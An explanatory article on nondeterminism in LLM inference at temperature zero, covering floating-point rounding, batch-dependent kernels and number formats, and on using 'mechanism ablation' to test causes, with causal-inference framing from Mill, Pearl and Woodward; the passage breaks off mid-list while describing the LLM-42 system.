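# Mechanism ablation: testing why a model's behaviour changed by varying how it is executed

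## Why the same model and prompt can give different outputs

A large language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its settings remove random sampling. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article published in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, at temperature zero. At that setting, the software always picks the token (a word or piece of a word) that the model scores highest, and it draws no random numbers. The answers came in 80 versions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" at token 103, while the other eight continued with "New York City".

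Both continuations are true, so it doesn't matter here which one the model produces, but the same effect can change test scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on the same questions at temperature zero under 12 set-ups, which differed in the type of graphics processor (GPU), the number of GPUs and the number of questions processed together. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is roughly three answers, but that is still enough to change how models rank.

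In each experiment, the *execution path* varied while the weights, the prompts and the rule for choosing words stayed the same. The execution path is the sequence of arithmetic operations, in a given number format, that software and hardware use to compute a model's output.

### From a prompt to a token

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, set during training. The software cuts the prompt into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by its weights and adds up the products. The lists the layers output are the model's *hidden states*.

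One last matrix, the final projection or *lm_head*, turns the hidden state at the end of the text into scores. It has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and the score of token v is

z(v) = W(v,1)·h(1) + W(v,2)·h(2) + … + W(v,d)·h(d)

where h is the hidden state, d is its length, and W(v,1) to W(v,d) are the weights in the row for v. These scores are the *logits*. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran most of their tests on TinyLlama, a small open model with 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. Every logit in TinyLlama is therefore a sum of 2,048 products, and the hidden state that goes into it has already come through 22 layers of similar sums.

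*Greedy decoding* chooses the token with the highest logit, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. In theory, the same weights and prompt give the same logits, and so the same token. But if one token differs, the rest of the answer can change too, because each token is part of the input to every later step.

### What a server adds

The formula for z(v) specifies which numbers to multiply and add, but not the order of the additions or how many digits to keep. A server's software sets both to make the computation fast.

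A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a processor. On a GPU, it divides the work among many cores that run at the same time. Software libraries contain different kernels for the same operation because the fastest way to divide the work depends on the size and shape of the input. The choice of kernel can change the text a model generates. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) used the same serving program throughout and replaced only the part that computes attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The generated text changed on 39 to 55 per cent of prompts.

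Servers also process requests together in groups called *batches*. Batching saves time because the GPU can fetch the weights from memory once and apply them to every request in the batch. Users don't control how requests are grouped. If someone submits the same prompt repeatedly, it may share a batch with other people's requests, and the batch size changes from one submission to the next (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025).

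For each earlier token, attention needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value. These stay the same as the answer grows, so the server stores them in a *KV cache* instead of recomputing them for every new token.

Finally, number formats differ in how many bits they use and how they divide them. A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with some bits (the exponent) holding the scale and others (the fraction, or mantissa) holding the digits. FP32 uses 32 bits. FP16 and BF16 both use 16, but FP16 keeps more digits while BF16 covers a wider range. FP8 uses eight bits.

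| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap between neighbouring numbers near 5 | Nearest value to 1.00012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.0000005 | 1.00012004 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.004 | 1.0 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.03 | 1.0 |

The last column is an example from Yuan and colleagues. Neither 16-bit format can represent 1.00012, so the processor rounds it to 1.

### Sums that depend on their grouping

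Ordinary addition is *associative*, meaning that (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). Floating-point addition is not, because the processor rounds after each step.

Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the rounding with a decimal format that keeps three significant digits. In that format 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, since the exact answer, 1253.4, has too many digits. Now add 23.4 a second time, in two groupings:

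- (1230 + 23.4) + 23.4: the first addition gives 1250, and 1250 + 23.4 = 1273.4, which rounds to 1270.
- 1230 + (23.4 + 23.4): the bracket gives 46.8 exactly, and 1230 + 46.8 = 1276.8, which rounds to 1280.

The inputs are the same and every rounding is correct, yet the totals differ by 10. In the first grouping, each small number is added to the large one separately and loses digits to rounding. In the second, the two small numbers are added together first, and their sum is large enough to make the total round up.

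The number formats that language models use behave the same way. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, where the next number above 1 is 1.0078125. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is about 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added. In FP32 both orders give the same result, but Yuan and colleagues show that the order still matters in FP32 when adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. More digits make the discrepancy smaller and rarer but don't eliminate it.

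A longer sum can give more different results, depending on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true total is zero, shuffled and added them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

A kernel that adds 100 products can work through them in order on one core, or give 20 to each of five cores and then combine the five partial totals. The two methods round different intermediate results, so their answers can differ in the last digits. *Floating Point and IEEE-754 Compliance for NVIDIA GPUs* (Whitehead and Fit-Florea) gives results for a sum of four products computed serially, as a tree of pairs, and with an instruction that multiplies and adds in one rounding. None of these methods is faulty, but they give 0.0559588074, 0.0559587478 and 0.0559587515 respectively, while the exact value begins 0.0559587528. The documentation for PyTorch,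 the library that much of this software is built on, warns that PyTorch does not guarantee bit-for-bit equal results for mathematically identical computations.

Batch size can affect a model's output because it can determine how a kernel splits its sums. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum across several cores. The numbers in a user's request may therefore be grouped differently at busy and quiet times. This changes where rounding happens, but no information passes between requests.

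The KV cache can have a similar effect. Suppose an attention kernel sums over blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it processes the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, whereas all 128 tokens processed together fill exactly four. Adding five partial sums instead of four may change the last digits of the result.

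Engineers call a kernel *batch-invariant* if it gives a request bit-identical results whatever else is in the batch. Most fast kernels lack this property, but some servers offer it as an option, including vLLM, a widely used open-source server, through its *batch invariance* setting.

### When the last digits change the word

Most of the time such differences have no visible effect, because greedy decoding uses only the order of the logits. Take a model with a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, whose logits are 5.013 and 5.010. The gap between the two highest logits is the *top-two margin*, here 0.003, and greedy decoding picks A. Suppose that a second execution path shifts the logits slightly:

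| Shift in A | Shift in B | New logits (A, B) | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.004 | −0.004 | 5.009, 5.006 | A |
| −0.001 | +0.001 | 5.012, 5.011 | A |
| −0.002 | +0.002 | 5.011, 5.012 | B |
| +0.001 | +0.005 | 5.014, 5.015 | B |

The shifts in the first row are larger than those in the third, but they move both logits equally, so the order doesn't change. In the last row both logits rise, but B's rises enough to overtake A's. With two tokens, B overtakes A when it gains more on A than the original margin between them. A *token flip* occurs when two execution paths produce different next tokens at the same step.

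If the logits had been 5.013 and 3.010, none of these shifts would have come close to changing the choice. Rounding disturbs the logits whether the top-two margin is large or small, but a disturbance this small can change the chosen word only when the two candidates are almost level.

The same holds for probabilities. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, and with two tokens the probability of A depends only on the difference between their logits. A difference of 0.003 gives A a probability of just under 50.1 per cent, while a difference of 6 gives it about 99.75 per cent. Moving the logits by a few thousandths shifts the first probability by about 0.1 percentage points and the second by about 0.001. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities across batch sizes, models and GPUs and finds that those close to zero or one barely vary.

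Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran fixed passages of text through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, both alone and in a batch of 32, and compared the top-ranked token at each of 32,640 positions. The top token changed at 62 positions, or 0.19 per cent, all of which had a margin below 0.05. Only 4.3 per cent of all positions had margins that small, and more than 95 per cent of those kept the same token.

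Yuan and colleagues found that a larger model's top candidate changed when they ran the same question with a different set-up. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91. In the other, "have" had 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64. The ratio of the first two percentages gives a logit margin of about 0.125, which is the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the logits lay in that range, a single step of rounding would account for the swap.

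Coarse formats can also reduce the margin to zero. BF16 rounds the logits 5.013 and 5.010 both to 5.0, and FP16 rounds both to 5.01171875, while a finer format such as FP32 keeps them distinct. When the logits tie, the software applies its tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the token with the lower number in the vocabulary. Exact ties are common where outputs diverge. Du and colleagues gave TinyLlama 100 school mathematics problems in BF16 and again in FP16. The outputs differed on 59 problems, and in 30 of those the top two logits were exactly equal in BF16 at the step where the researchers measured the margin.

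### Chance, unstable runs and different paths

People often use "nondeterminism" for three separate things, and the remedy for one does nothing for the others.

Random sampling is a deliberate source of variation. At temperatures above zero, the software draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. In the two-token example, it would pick B almost half the time at temperature one. Fixing the *seed*, the starting value of the random-number generator, makes the draws repeatable. vLLM's documentation describes such a seed, but notes that even its reproducible settings give reproducible results only on the same hardware and the same vLLM version. A seed has no effect on greedy decoding, which makes no random draws.

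*Run-to-run nondeterminism* means that a program returns different numbers when run again on exactly the same inputs. It can arise when several cores add their partial results into one shared total in whatever order they finish. The test is to repeat the computation with everything held fixed, including the rest of the batch. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran every passage alone a second time and found no flips. Accounts differ on how much it explains of the variation users see on ordinary servers. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of sums to thread scheduling, while Thinking Machines Lab attributes it to batch size.

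Two execution paths differ deterministically when each gives the same result every time but the two results differ. NVIDIA notes in a white paper that adding up a list of products serially gives exactly the same answer on any system that follows the floating-point standard, and that this answer may differ from the tree method's. Du and colleagues found the same kind of difference in whole texts. TinyLlama's repeated BF16 runs were bit-identical, but its BF16 and FP16 outputs matched on only 41 of the 100 mathematics problems.

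A user of a public server can easily mistake a path difference for chance, because they cannot tell which requests shared the batch. The number of paths may be quite small, though. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty varied the batch size, batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced exactly the same number of flips and the same largest disturbance, which suggests that the software added numbers in the same order for all three. Someone who controls the server can repeat a given path and get the same tokens, so they can change one part of the path at a time and see whether the answer changes.

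## What a mechanism ablation is

A *mechanism ablation* is a test of why a model's behaviour changed. The researcher keeps the prompt, weights and decoding rule fixed, removes or replaces one suspected part of the execution path, and checks whether the change goes away. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, used the term for an experiment on 55 cases in which a prompt's score had differed between batch conditions in an earlier study. In the experiment, 22 of the 55 answers changed category on ordinary vLLM, and none did with vLLM's batch invariance setting switched on.

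### The output as a function of four things

Write a model's output as

Y = f(p, w, d, e)

where p is the prompt, w the weights, d the decoding rule and e the execution path. For one prompt, the effect of moving from path e to path e′ is the difference between f(p, w, d, e) and f(p, w, d, e′). Answers are texts, which nobody can subtract, so the researcher first chooses a measurement m that turns an output into a number:

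effect(p) = m(f(p, w, d, e′)) − m(f(p, w, d, e))

Suppose m is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer that complies. An effect of +1 then means compliance turned into refusal, and −1 means the reverse. Either is a *label flip*, a change in the score or category of the whole answer. The choice of m matters because a new path can affect one measurement but not another. In the earlier two-token example, one of the shifts narrowed the gap between A and B by 0.002 without changing the token.

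An effect in this sense is specific to one prompt in one set of circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines the causal effect of X on Y the same way for deterministic systems, as the difference between the values Y takes when an intervention sets X to one value and then another against the same background. The same kernel swap may flip a token on one prompt and do nothing on another, so a rate such as 22 in 55 describes those 55 cases and isn't a fixed property of the kernel.

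The behaviour change to be explained is usually already an effect of this kind. For example, the same prompt might get one answer when the server is quiet and another when it is busy. A mechanism ablation measures that effect twice, once with the suspected factor in place and once without it, so the full design has four runs.

Using the three-digit sums from earlier, suppose token B's score is 1230 + 23.4 + 23.4 and token A's score is 1270, with ties going to A. When the batch is small, the standard kernel splits the sum and adds the two smaller numbers on a separate core. When the batch is large, it adds all three numbers in sequence on one core. The batch-invariant kernel always adds them in sequence.

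| Kernel | Small batch | Large batch | Does the token change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | B scores 1280, so B wins | B scores 1270, so A wins the tie | Yes |
| Batch-invariant | B scores 1270, so A wins the tie | B scores 1270, so A wins the tie | No |

The ablation removes the difference but doesn't give the better answer. B's exact score is 1276.8, so exact arithmetic would choose B, but the batch-invariant kernel chooses A every time.

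### What "held fixed" requires

The prompt is the sequence of tokens that enters the model. It usually contains more than the user's text, because software wraps that text in a template with a system prompt and markers for each speaker's turn. A template that inserts today's date gives a different prompt tomorrow, even if the user types the same text. Comparing the token IDs of two runs is the safe way to check that their prompts are identical.

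Even then, the inputs stay equal only until the first token flip. This doesn't matter for a label flip, because the label describes the whole answer and the divergence is part of how the label changed. To measure effects on single tokens, a researcher has to feed both paths the same text at every step, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did with their fixed passages.

The weights here are the numbers in the processor's memory when the run starts. They can differ between two runs that load the same file, if the software converts the file on loading. The decoding rule covers everything that turns logits into text: the tie-breaking rule, the length limit, the stopping conditions and, above temperature zero, the random draws.

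The execution path has to change in only one respect. Kadadekar ran both modes on the same H100 GPU machine with the same version of vLLM, and sent each prompt the way the original study had. It also helps to run each path twice. If a path's outputs differ between the two runs, that nondeterminism could create a flip or hide one.

### Mill, Pearl and Woodward on a kernel swap

This comparison uses what John Stuart Mill called the Method of Difference in *A System of Logic* (1843). If two instances agree in every circumstance except one, and the phenomenon occurs only in the instance that has the extra circumstance, then that circumstance is the cause or a necessary part of the cause. In a kernel swap, the prompt, the weights, the decoding rule and the rest of the path stay the same, and the extra circumstance is the standard kernel.

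Mill contrasted this with the Method of Agreement, which looks for something common to many instances of a phenomenon. An engineer who collects flipped answers and notices that they all came from large batches is using the Method of Agreement. Mill thought this method was weak because the same kind of effect can have different causes in different cases. Two selfish people might have a single circumstance of their education in common that has nothing to do with their selfishness. Some of the engineer's flips might come from a kernel and others from a number format, and the large batches could be a coincidence. The Method of Difference avoids this problem because it adds or removes one circumstance in a single case. But Mill noted that the effect might still come from the means of making the change rather than from the change itself.

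Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, put the idea into equations, with one equation for each variable in a system. For the server in the worked example they could be

- b = L
- s = S(b)
- z = F(p, w, s)
- t = D(z)

where b is the batch size, set by the load L; s is the order of the additions, which the kernel chooses by batch size; z is the list of logits; and t is the token. An intervention, written do(x), deletes a variable's function and puts a constant in its place while the rest of the model stays unchanged, as *External Validity* (2015) explains. A batch-invariant kernel does this to the second equation: s = S(b) becomes s = s₀. The batch can still grow and shrink, but it no longer affects the order.

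Few kernel swaps fit the scheme so neatly. If an engineer replaces one attention kernel with another that also adapts to the batch, the swap replaces S(b) with a different function of b rather than a constant. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) allows this, since it lets any assignment in a model replace another and treats the constant as the most common choice. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) calls replacement with a constant a *hard* intervention and replacement with a new function a *soft* one. The difference is important for a mechanism ablation because only the constant removes the dependence on the batch. Under a second batch-dependent kernel, other prompts may flip and the total may stay as high as before, even if batch-dependent order was the right explanation.

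An equation can also contain a variable that makes no difference over the range a researcher tries. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) discusses deterministic models like this, whose graphs may include arrows that the underlying mechanisms never use. Geiger and colleagues count one variable as a cause of another only if some change in the first changes the second while everything else is held fixed. On the server that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used, S(b) was probably constant from a batch size of 16 upwards, so an ablation comparing batch sizes of 16 and 64 would have shown no change to explain.

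Setting a variable is different from observing it. A barometer predicts storms because low air pressure both changes its reading and brings storms, but moving the needle by hand won't cause a storm. Batch size on a busy public server might likewise predict flips without causing them. Heavy load makes batches larger and might also send some requests to a second type of GPU, so flips would accompany large batches even if the GPU caused all of them. A researcher can rule out this explanation by setting the batch size directly on one GPU.

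Pearl's operator describes the altered system but doesn't establish whether any real procedure could change only that equation. The philosopher James Woodward's conditions apply to the procedure, so they also address Mill's doubt about the means of making the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four of these conditions for an intervention on X with respect to Y. Below, the intervention is switching to the batch-invariant kernel, X is the order of additions and Y is the model's answer.

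| Condition | Kernel swap that meets it | Kernel swap that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention alone sets X | The new kernel fixes the order for every input | The software falls back to the standard kernel for some input sizes |
| It affects Y only through X | The new kernel changes the order and nothing else | The same switch also changes the number format |
| It has no cause that affects Y by another route | Every prompt runs under both kernels on one GPU | The researcher uses the new kernel only on a newer GPU |
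| Other causes of Y keep their values | The researcher empties the KV cache before both runs | A restart to load the new kernel empties a cache that the first run had used |

The second condition is easy to break without noticing. In the encyclopedia's example, a drug has no effect of its own, but patients recover because being given it produces a placebo effect. A software switch that changes several things at once can break the condition in the same way.

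The fourth condition exempts anything that lies between X and Y. Changing the order changes the logits and may change the text generated so far. These changes should happen, because the order affects the answer through them.

### Four claims and the experiment each one needs

People who report a kernel swap may be making any of four claims about the suspected factor, and evidence that supports one claim is often not enough to support the next.

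The weakest claim is that the factor *makes a difference*. Two runs of one prompt establish this if they differ only in that factor and give different outputs. In the worked example, a small batch gives B under the standard kernel and A under the batch-invariant one. Failing to find such a prompt establishes much less, since most tokens have margins too wide for rounding to matter. Even a positive result doesn't explain why the answer changed with the batch, which was the original puzzle, because it compares two kernels at one batch size.

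To show that the change *requires* the factor, a researcher has to run the full set of four and find that the change appears with the factor in place and disappears without it. Kadadekar, for example, concludes that the flips depend on the non-invariant execution path on the tested version of vLLM and the tested GPU. He explicitly leaves other serving programs, larger models and random sampling to separate ablations.

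More than one factor can be necessary for the same change in behaviour. Suppose the processor in the worked example kept five significant digits instead of three. Both groupings would then give 1276.8, B would win at every batch size, and the flip would vanish with the standard kernel still in place. The flip depends on both the batch-dependent order and the coarse format, so ablating either one would remove it. A researcher who ran only one of these ablations might report having found "the" cause, but Mill's phrase "a necessary part of the cause" would be more accurate.

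To show that the factor *suffices*, the researcher starts from a set-up without the change and adds only the suspected factor. For batch size, the researcher sends the request by itself but forces the kernel to add in the order it would use for a large batch. If the answer changes from B to A with no other request on the server, the order is enough to produce the change. If the answer stays at B, something else about large batches must be involved. Geiger and colleagues describe a similar test inside neural networks, where researchers who think a small circuit produces a behaviour disable every connection outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Whether a factor suffices always depends on the other conditions, though. The order of additions changes this token only because the two scores are close and the number format is coarse.

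A factor can be sufficient to cause a change without being necessary for it. Suppose the attention kernel and the matrix-multiplication kernel both depend on the batch, and either one alone could flip the token. Making only one of them batch-invariant leaves the flip in place, because the other can still cause it. To show that each kernel can cause the flip, the researcher would have to make both batch-invariant, confirm that the flip is gone, and then restore the original kernels one at a time.

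The strongest claim is that the factor works *through the stated steps*. The usual explanation of batch effects is a chain: the batch size changes the order of additions, the order changes the rounding, the rounding shifts the logits, and the shift is larger than the top-two margin. Showing that the first and last links go together says little about the ones in between. Mediation analysis, which Geiger and colleagues define for deterministic models, splits an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that goes around it. Applied to B's score in the worked example, as the batch goes from small to large:

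- The total effect is 1270 − 1280 = −10.
- The direct effect comes from enlarging the batch while holding the order of additions at its small-batch setting. The score stays at 1280, so this effect is 0.
- The indirect effect comes from keeping the batch small and imposing the large-batch order. The score falls to 1270, so this effect is −10.

The whole effect therefore passes through the order. A batch-invariant kernel gives evidence of the direct kind because it keeps the order fixed while the batch varies, though that order may differ from both of the orders the standard kernel uses. Forcing the large-batch order on a single request gives evidence of the indirect kind.

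Later links need their own tests. The changed tokens in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiment all had narrow margins, as the last link predicts, but the researchers observed those margins rather than setting them. A direct test would widen the margin by adding a constant to the leading token's logit on both paths, then check whether the flip stops.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction for research on refusals. If changing a model's hidden states changes how often it refuses, researchers may conclude that intervening on those states affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt.

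Joshi and colleagues are even more doubtful about counterfactual claims, which concern what would have happened on one input under an intervention that nobody observed. Such claims are unusually easy to test for execution paths, because a researcher can run the same prompt down two repeatable paths and compare the results, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. This works only if the original path is known. If a flipped answer came from a public server that kept no record of the batch, the researcher can show that a certain path would produce that answer, but not that the server used it.

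### Neighbouring methods

In an ordinary ablation study, machine learning researchers remove part of a system, such as a type of layer or a training step, and measure how far performance falls. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained models, do something similar to hidden states. Geiger and colleagues list the common versions: replacing the values with zeros, averages over many inputs or values from another input, or adding random noise. They compare the practice to lesion studies in neuroscience, where damage to a brain region helps show what that region does.

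All of those interventions change which function the model computes. A mechanism ablation changes only how the hardware and software compute it, so in exact arithmetic the two execution paths would give identical logits. A large drop in accuracy after removing a layer suggests that the layer contributes a lot, but a kernel swap can flip many answers without changing accuracy if as many become right as become wrong.

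*Activation patching* replaces internal values during a run, usually with values saved from a run on another prompt. Researchers might take the hidden state from a prompt that the model refuses, insert it while the model processes a harmless prompt, and see whether the model now refuses. This helps to locate the information that the behaviour depends on. It changes part of the input to the later layers but keeps the same kernels, number format and batch. Activation patching overlaps with mechanism ablation when the inserted values come from the same prompt run on a different execution path. This can show which layer's rounding error was enough to flip a token, so it is one way to test the middle of the chain.

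Prompt perturbation varies p, for example by rewording a request or adding a space. Comparing model versions varies w, and when a company updates a public service, it may also change the decoding rule and the execution path. Both methods can reveal that a refusal is fragile, but they cannot explain why one prompt and one set of weights gave two different answers, because each method changes something that was the same for both answers.

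### Borderline cases

Exact arithmetic also gives a test for doubtful cases. A change belongs to the execution path if it would leave the output the same when nothing is rounded during the computation. Otherwise, it belongs to p, w or d.

Quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits to save memory, fails the test because it changes the weights. If a weight of 0.1234 is rounded to 0.12, the logits will differ even if the processor does the arithmetic exactly. An experiment that compares a quantised model with the original therefore compares two sets of weights. Kadadekar notes that this gives quantisation a fairly direct causal explanation, while batching can act through queueing, shared cache entries or execution order, and researchers have to find out which of these matter. Storing the KV cache in FP8 is different from quantising the weights because the cache holds intermediate results.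 Rounding them is part of the execution path, even though it is much coarser than any rounding difference caused by changing the order of operations.

Casting a checkpoint, the saved file of a model's weights, from BF16 to FP16 can change some weights because FP16 has a narrower range, even though it stores more digits. Every BF16 value between about 0.0000076 and 65,504 in size has an exact FP16 equivalent. Smaller values may lose digits, and those below about 0.00000003 become zero. A comparison such as the one Du and colleagues ran on TinyLlama holds the weights fixed only if no weight falls outside the exact range. Researchers can check this by converting the weights to FP16 and back to BF16 and looking for any that changed. An FP32 checkpoint is a bigger problem because BF16 and FP16 round its weights differently. Converting from BF16 to FP32 is always exact, so running a BF16 checkpoint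 in FP32 arithmetic leaves its weights unchanged.

Some fast attention kernels skip terms that are too small to matter much. Swapping one in changes the function being computed as well as how it is executed, because the sum has fewer terms and its total would differ even in exact arithmetic. A flip that follows the swap might come from the missing terms rather than from rounding.

Above temperature zero, a new random seed counts as a change to the decoding rule, so a different answer after reseeding is not evidence about the execution path. Even with the same seed, a request's draws depend on its position in the batch if the server uses one random-number generator for the whole batch. A change in batch size then alters the decoding as well as the arithmetic. Giving each request its own generator and seed keeps the draws the same.

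## Thread timing or batch size

Yuan and colleagues attribute varying output at temperature zero to thread timing. They say a GPU's threads (small streams of instructions) finish in a slightly different order each time, which can change the order of additions. In his Thinking Machines Lab article on nondeterminism, Horace He quotes a passage from their paper and argues that it misses the real cause, which he says is the changing batch size.

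Both explanations depend on rounding, and either could explain why a user who sends the same prompt twice gets two different answers. Running a kernel repeatedly on exactly the same inputs can distinguish them. If thread timing determines the order of additions, the result should still vary, but if batch size determines it, the result should be bitwise identical as long as the batch size stays the same.

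### One multiplication, a thousand times over

He filled two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices with random BF16 numbers, multiplied them on a GPU and saved the product. He then repeated the multiplication 1,000 times, and every entry matched the saved product exactly each time, although the GPU was running many threads in parallel and rounding to a coarse format.

Finding no difference means little unless the test would have detected one. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, showed that such a test can. They used *split-K* kernels, which cut each long sum into pieces, compute the pieces on different cores and then combine the partial totals. One version combined the totals with *atomic additions*, which include every total but in no guaranteed order, and another always combined them in the same order. They ran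 both versions 50 times on identical inputs, for six matrix shapes on each of three types of GPU. The atomic version gave a different result on every run in 15 of the 18 combinations, while the ordered version gave the same result every time in each of the 18.

So thread timing can change a result, and repeating a multiplication usually reveals it. But in the other three combinations, all with the shape of an lm_head matrix, the atomic version happened to give the same result 50 times.

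Language models avoid the problem because the kernels that compute logits from a prompt rarely need atomic additions. A kernel with many sums to compute gives each core whole sums, and a kernel that has to split a sum can still combine the partial totals in a fixed order. Fixing the order adds almost no time, and Cooper and colleagues' ordered version was 4.2 per cent faster than the atomic one at the median. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) also report in *LLM-42* that these kernels don't use atomic additions. The multiplication that He repeated covers only one operation at one size, so his case against thread timing depends heavily on the other kernels not using atomic additions either.

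To test batch size, He took a matrix of 2,048 rows and multiplied its first row alone by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Then he multiplied all 2,048 rows by the same matrix and compared the first row of the result with the earlier answer. The two should be equal, but they differed by up to 1,669.25. Rerunning the script gives the same gap, whereas a gap caused by thread timing would vary between runs. His choice of numbers exaggerates the effect, because each entry is a sum of 4,096 products of up to a million in size, which mostly cancel and leave a total no larger than about 1.7 million.

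A server can therefore return the same answers to the same set of requests and still look random to each user. According to He, CPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips) have the same problem as GPUs.

### How batch size changes the order of additions

Three operations in a standard model involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

Normalisation keeps the numbers in a hidden state at a steady scale. The common version, RMSNorm, computes

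y(i) = w(i)·x(i) / √((x(1)² + x(2)² + … + x(d)²) / d)

for each token, where x is the token's hidden state and w is a list of weights. When there are at least as many tokens as cores, the kernel gives each token's sum of squares to one core. Going from 200 tokens to 2,000 then changes nothing, because each core simply handles more tokens in turn. With fewer tokens than cores, a fast kernel splits the sums, while a batch-invariant kernel can keep each sum on one core and leave the other cores idle. He considers that tolerable, since a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

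In a matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the output into tiles and assigns each tile to a core, which computes all the sums in it. A 1,024 × 1,024 output has only 64 tiles of 128 × 128, too few for a GPU with more than 100 cores. A fast kernel may then use split-K, which changes how every sum is grouped. A small batch can also change which instructions the kernel uses. GPUs have special circuits called *tensor cores*. Each tensor core instruction processes a tile of a certain size, and different instructions may add numbers in different orders. With 32 rows in the batch, most of the work done by an instruction built for 256 would be wasted, so a fast kernel switches to a smaller one. The batch-invariant kernel by He uses one tile size and one instruction for every batch, and it never splits the sums.

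An engineer could also keep the order of addition the same by splitting every sum, whatever the batch size. According to *CoRun* (2026), this does unnecessary work at a batch size of four, when there are already enough rows to keep the GPU busy, but never splitting leaves much of the GPU idle at a batch size of one.

Attention is harder because it also sums over the earlier tokens in the text. The order must not depend on how many requests the server is handling or on how many of one request's tokens it processes at a time. Part of the solution is to write new keys and values into the KV cache before attention starts, so that the kernel always reads one continuous list. But when the model generates one token at a time from a long text, the kernel has to split the list to keep the GPU busy. Kernels usually decide how many pieces they need and make the pieces equal. Suppose there are four pieces,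 and the server processes the 1,000th token either by itself or together with the tokens up to the 1,200th:

| Way of splitting | Cuts when the token is alone | Cuts when the chunk runs to token 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal pieces | 250, 500, 750 | 300, 600, 900 |
| Pieces of 256 tokens | 256, 512, 768 | 256, 512, 768, 1,024 |

Dividing the tokens into a set number of equal pieces moves the cuts, which changes how the 1,000th token's sum is grouped. With pieces of 256 tokens, that sum always has three full pieces and one of 232, because the next cut, at 1,024, is beyond the tokens that the 1,000th token can attend to. This is why He's batch-invariant attention fixes the size of the pieces and lets their number vary.

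### From 80 answers to one

He then put the batch-invariant kernels into vLLM and repeated the Feynman experiment with Qwen3-235B. All 1,000 answers were now identical for their full 1,000 tokens, instead of splitting into 80 versions from token 103.

This result alone doesn't rule out thread timing. Kernels that always add in a fixed order remove both races between threads and dependence on the batch, so either explanation predicts a single answer. The evidence for batch size over thread timing comes from the repeated multiplication. He also doesn't report the batch sizes for the 80 versions, so readers can't match a particular answer to a particular load.

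To vary the batching, Gond and colleagues ran 350 chatbot requests through Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then sent the same requests at a rate of six per second so that the server batched them together. For most of the 80 requests they plot, the two answers matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, there was usually almost no matching text before the next difference.

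Batch invariance makes the server slower, though estimates of the cost vary:

| Who measured it | What they compared | Standard | Batch-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Time for 1,000 short answers from Qwen3-8B on one GPU | 26 seconds | 55 seconds, or 42 with better attention code |
| Gond and colleagues | Peak speed of one matrix multiplication, in trillions of operations per second | 527 | 194 |
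| Gond and colleagues | Tokens per second with 11 requests on SGLang, another open-source server | 931 | 415 |

Thinking Machines Lab reports a performance loss of about 20 per cent on matrix multiplication. Gond and colleagues measured a loss of 63 per cent, which they attribute to the batch-invariant kernel not using split-K or certain newer hardware features. In their test with 11 requests, all 11 had to use the slower kernels even though only one needed a repeatable answer.

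### Checking tokens instead of replacing kernels

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, keeps the fast kernels and checks their output. It relies on *position invariance*, a property of most standard kernels. With this property, a request gets the same result wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the total batch size stays the same.

The design borrows from *speculative decoding*, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them all at once. In LLM-42, one model does both jobs:

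1. The server generates a run of tokens, typically 32 to 64, with the fast kernels and whatever batch it has.
2. It replays those tokens in a single pass that always has the same shape, adding dummy tokens if there are too few.
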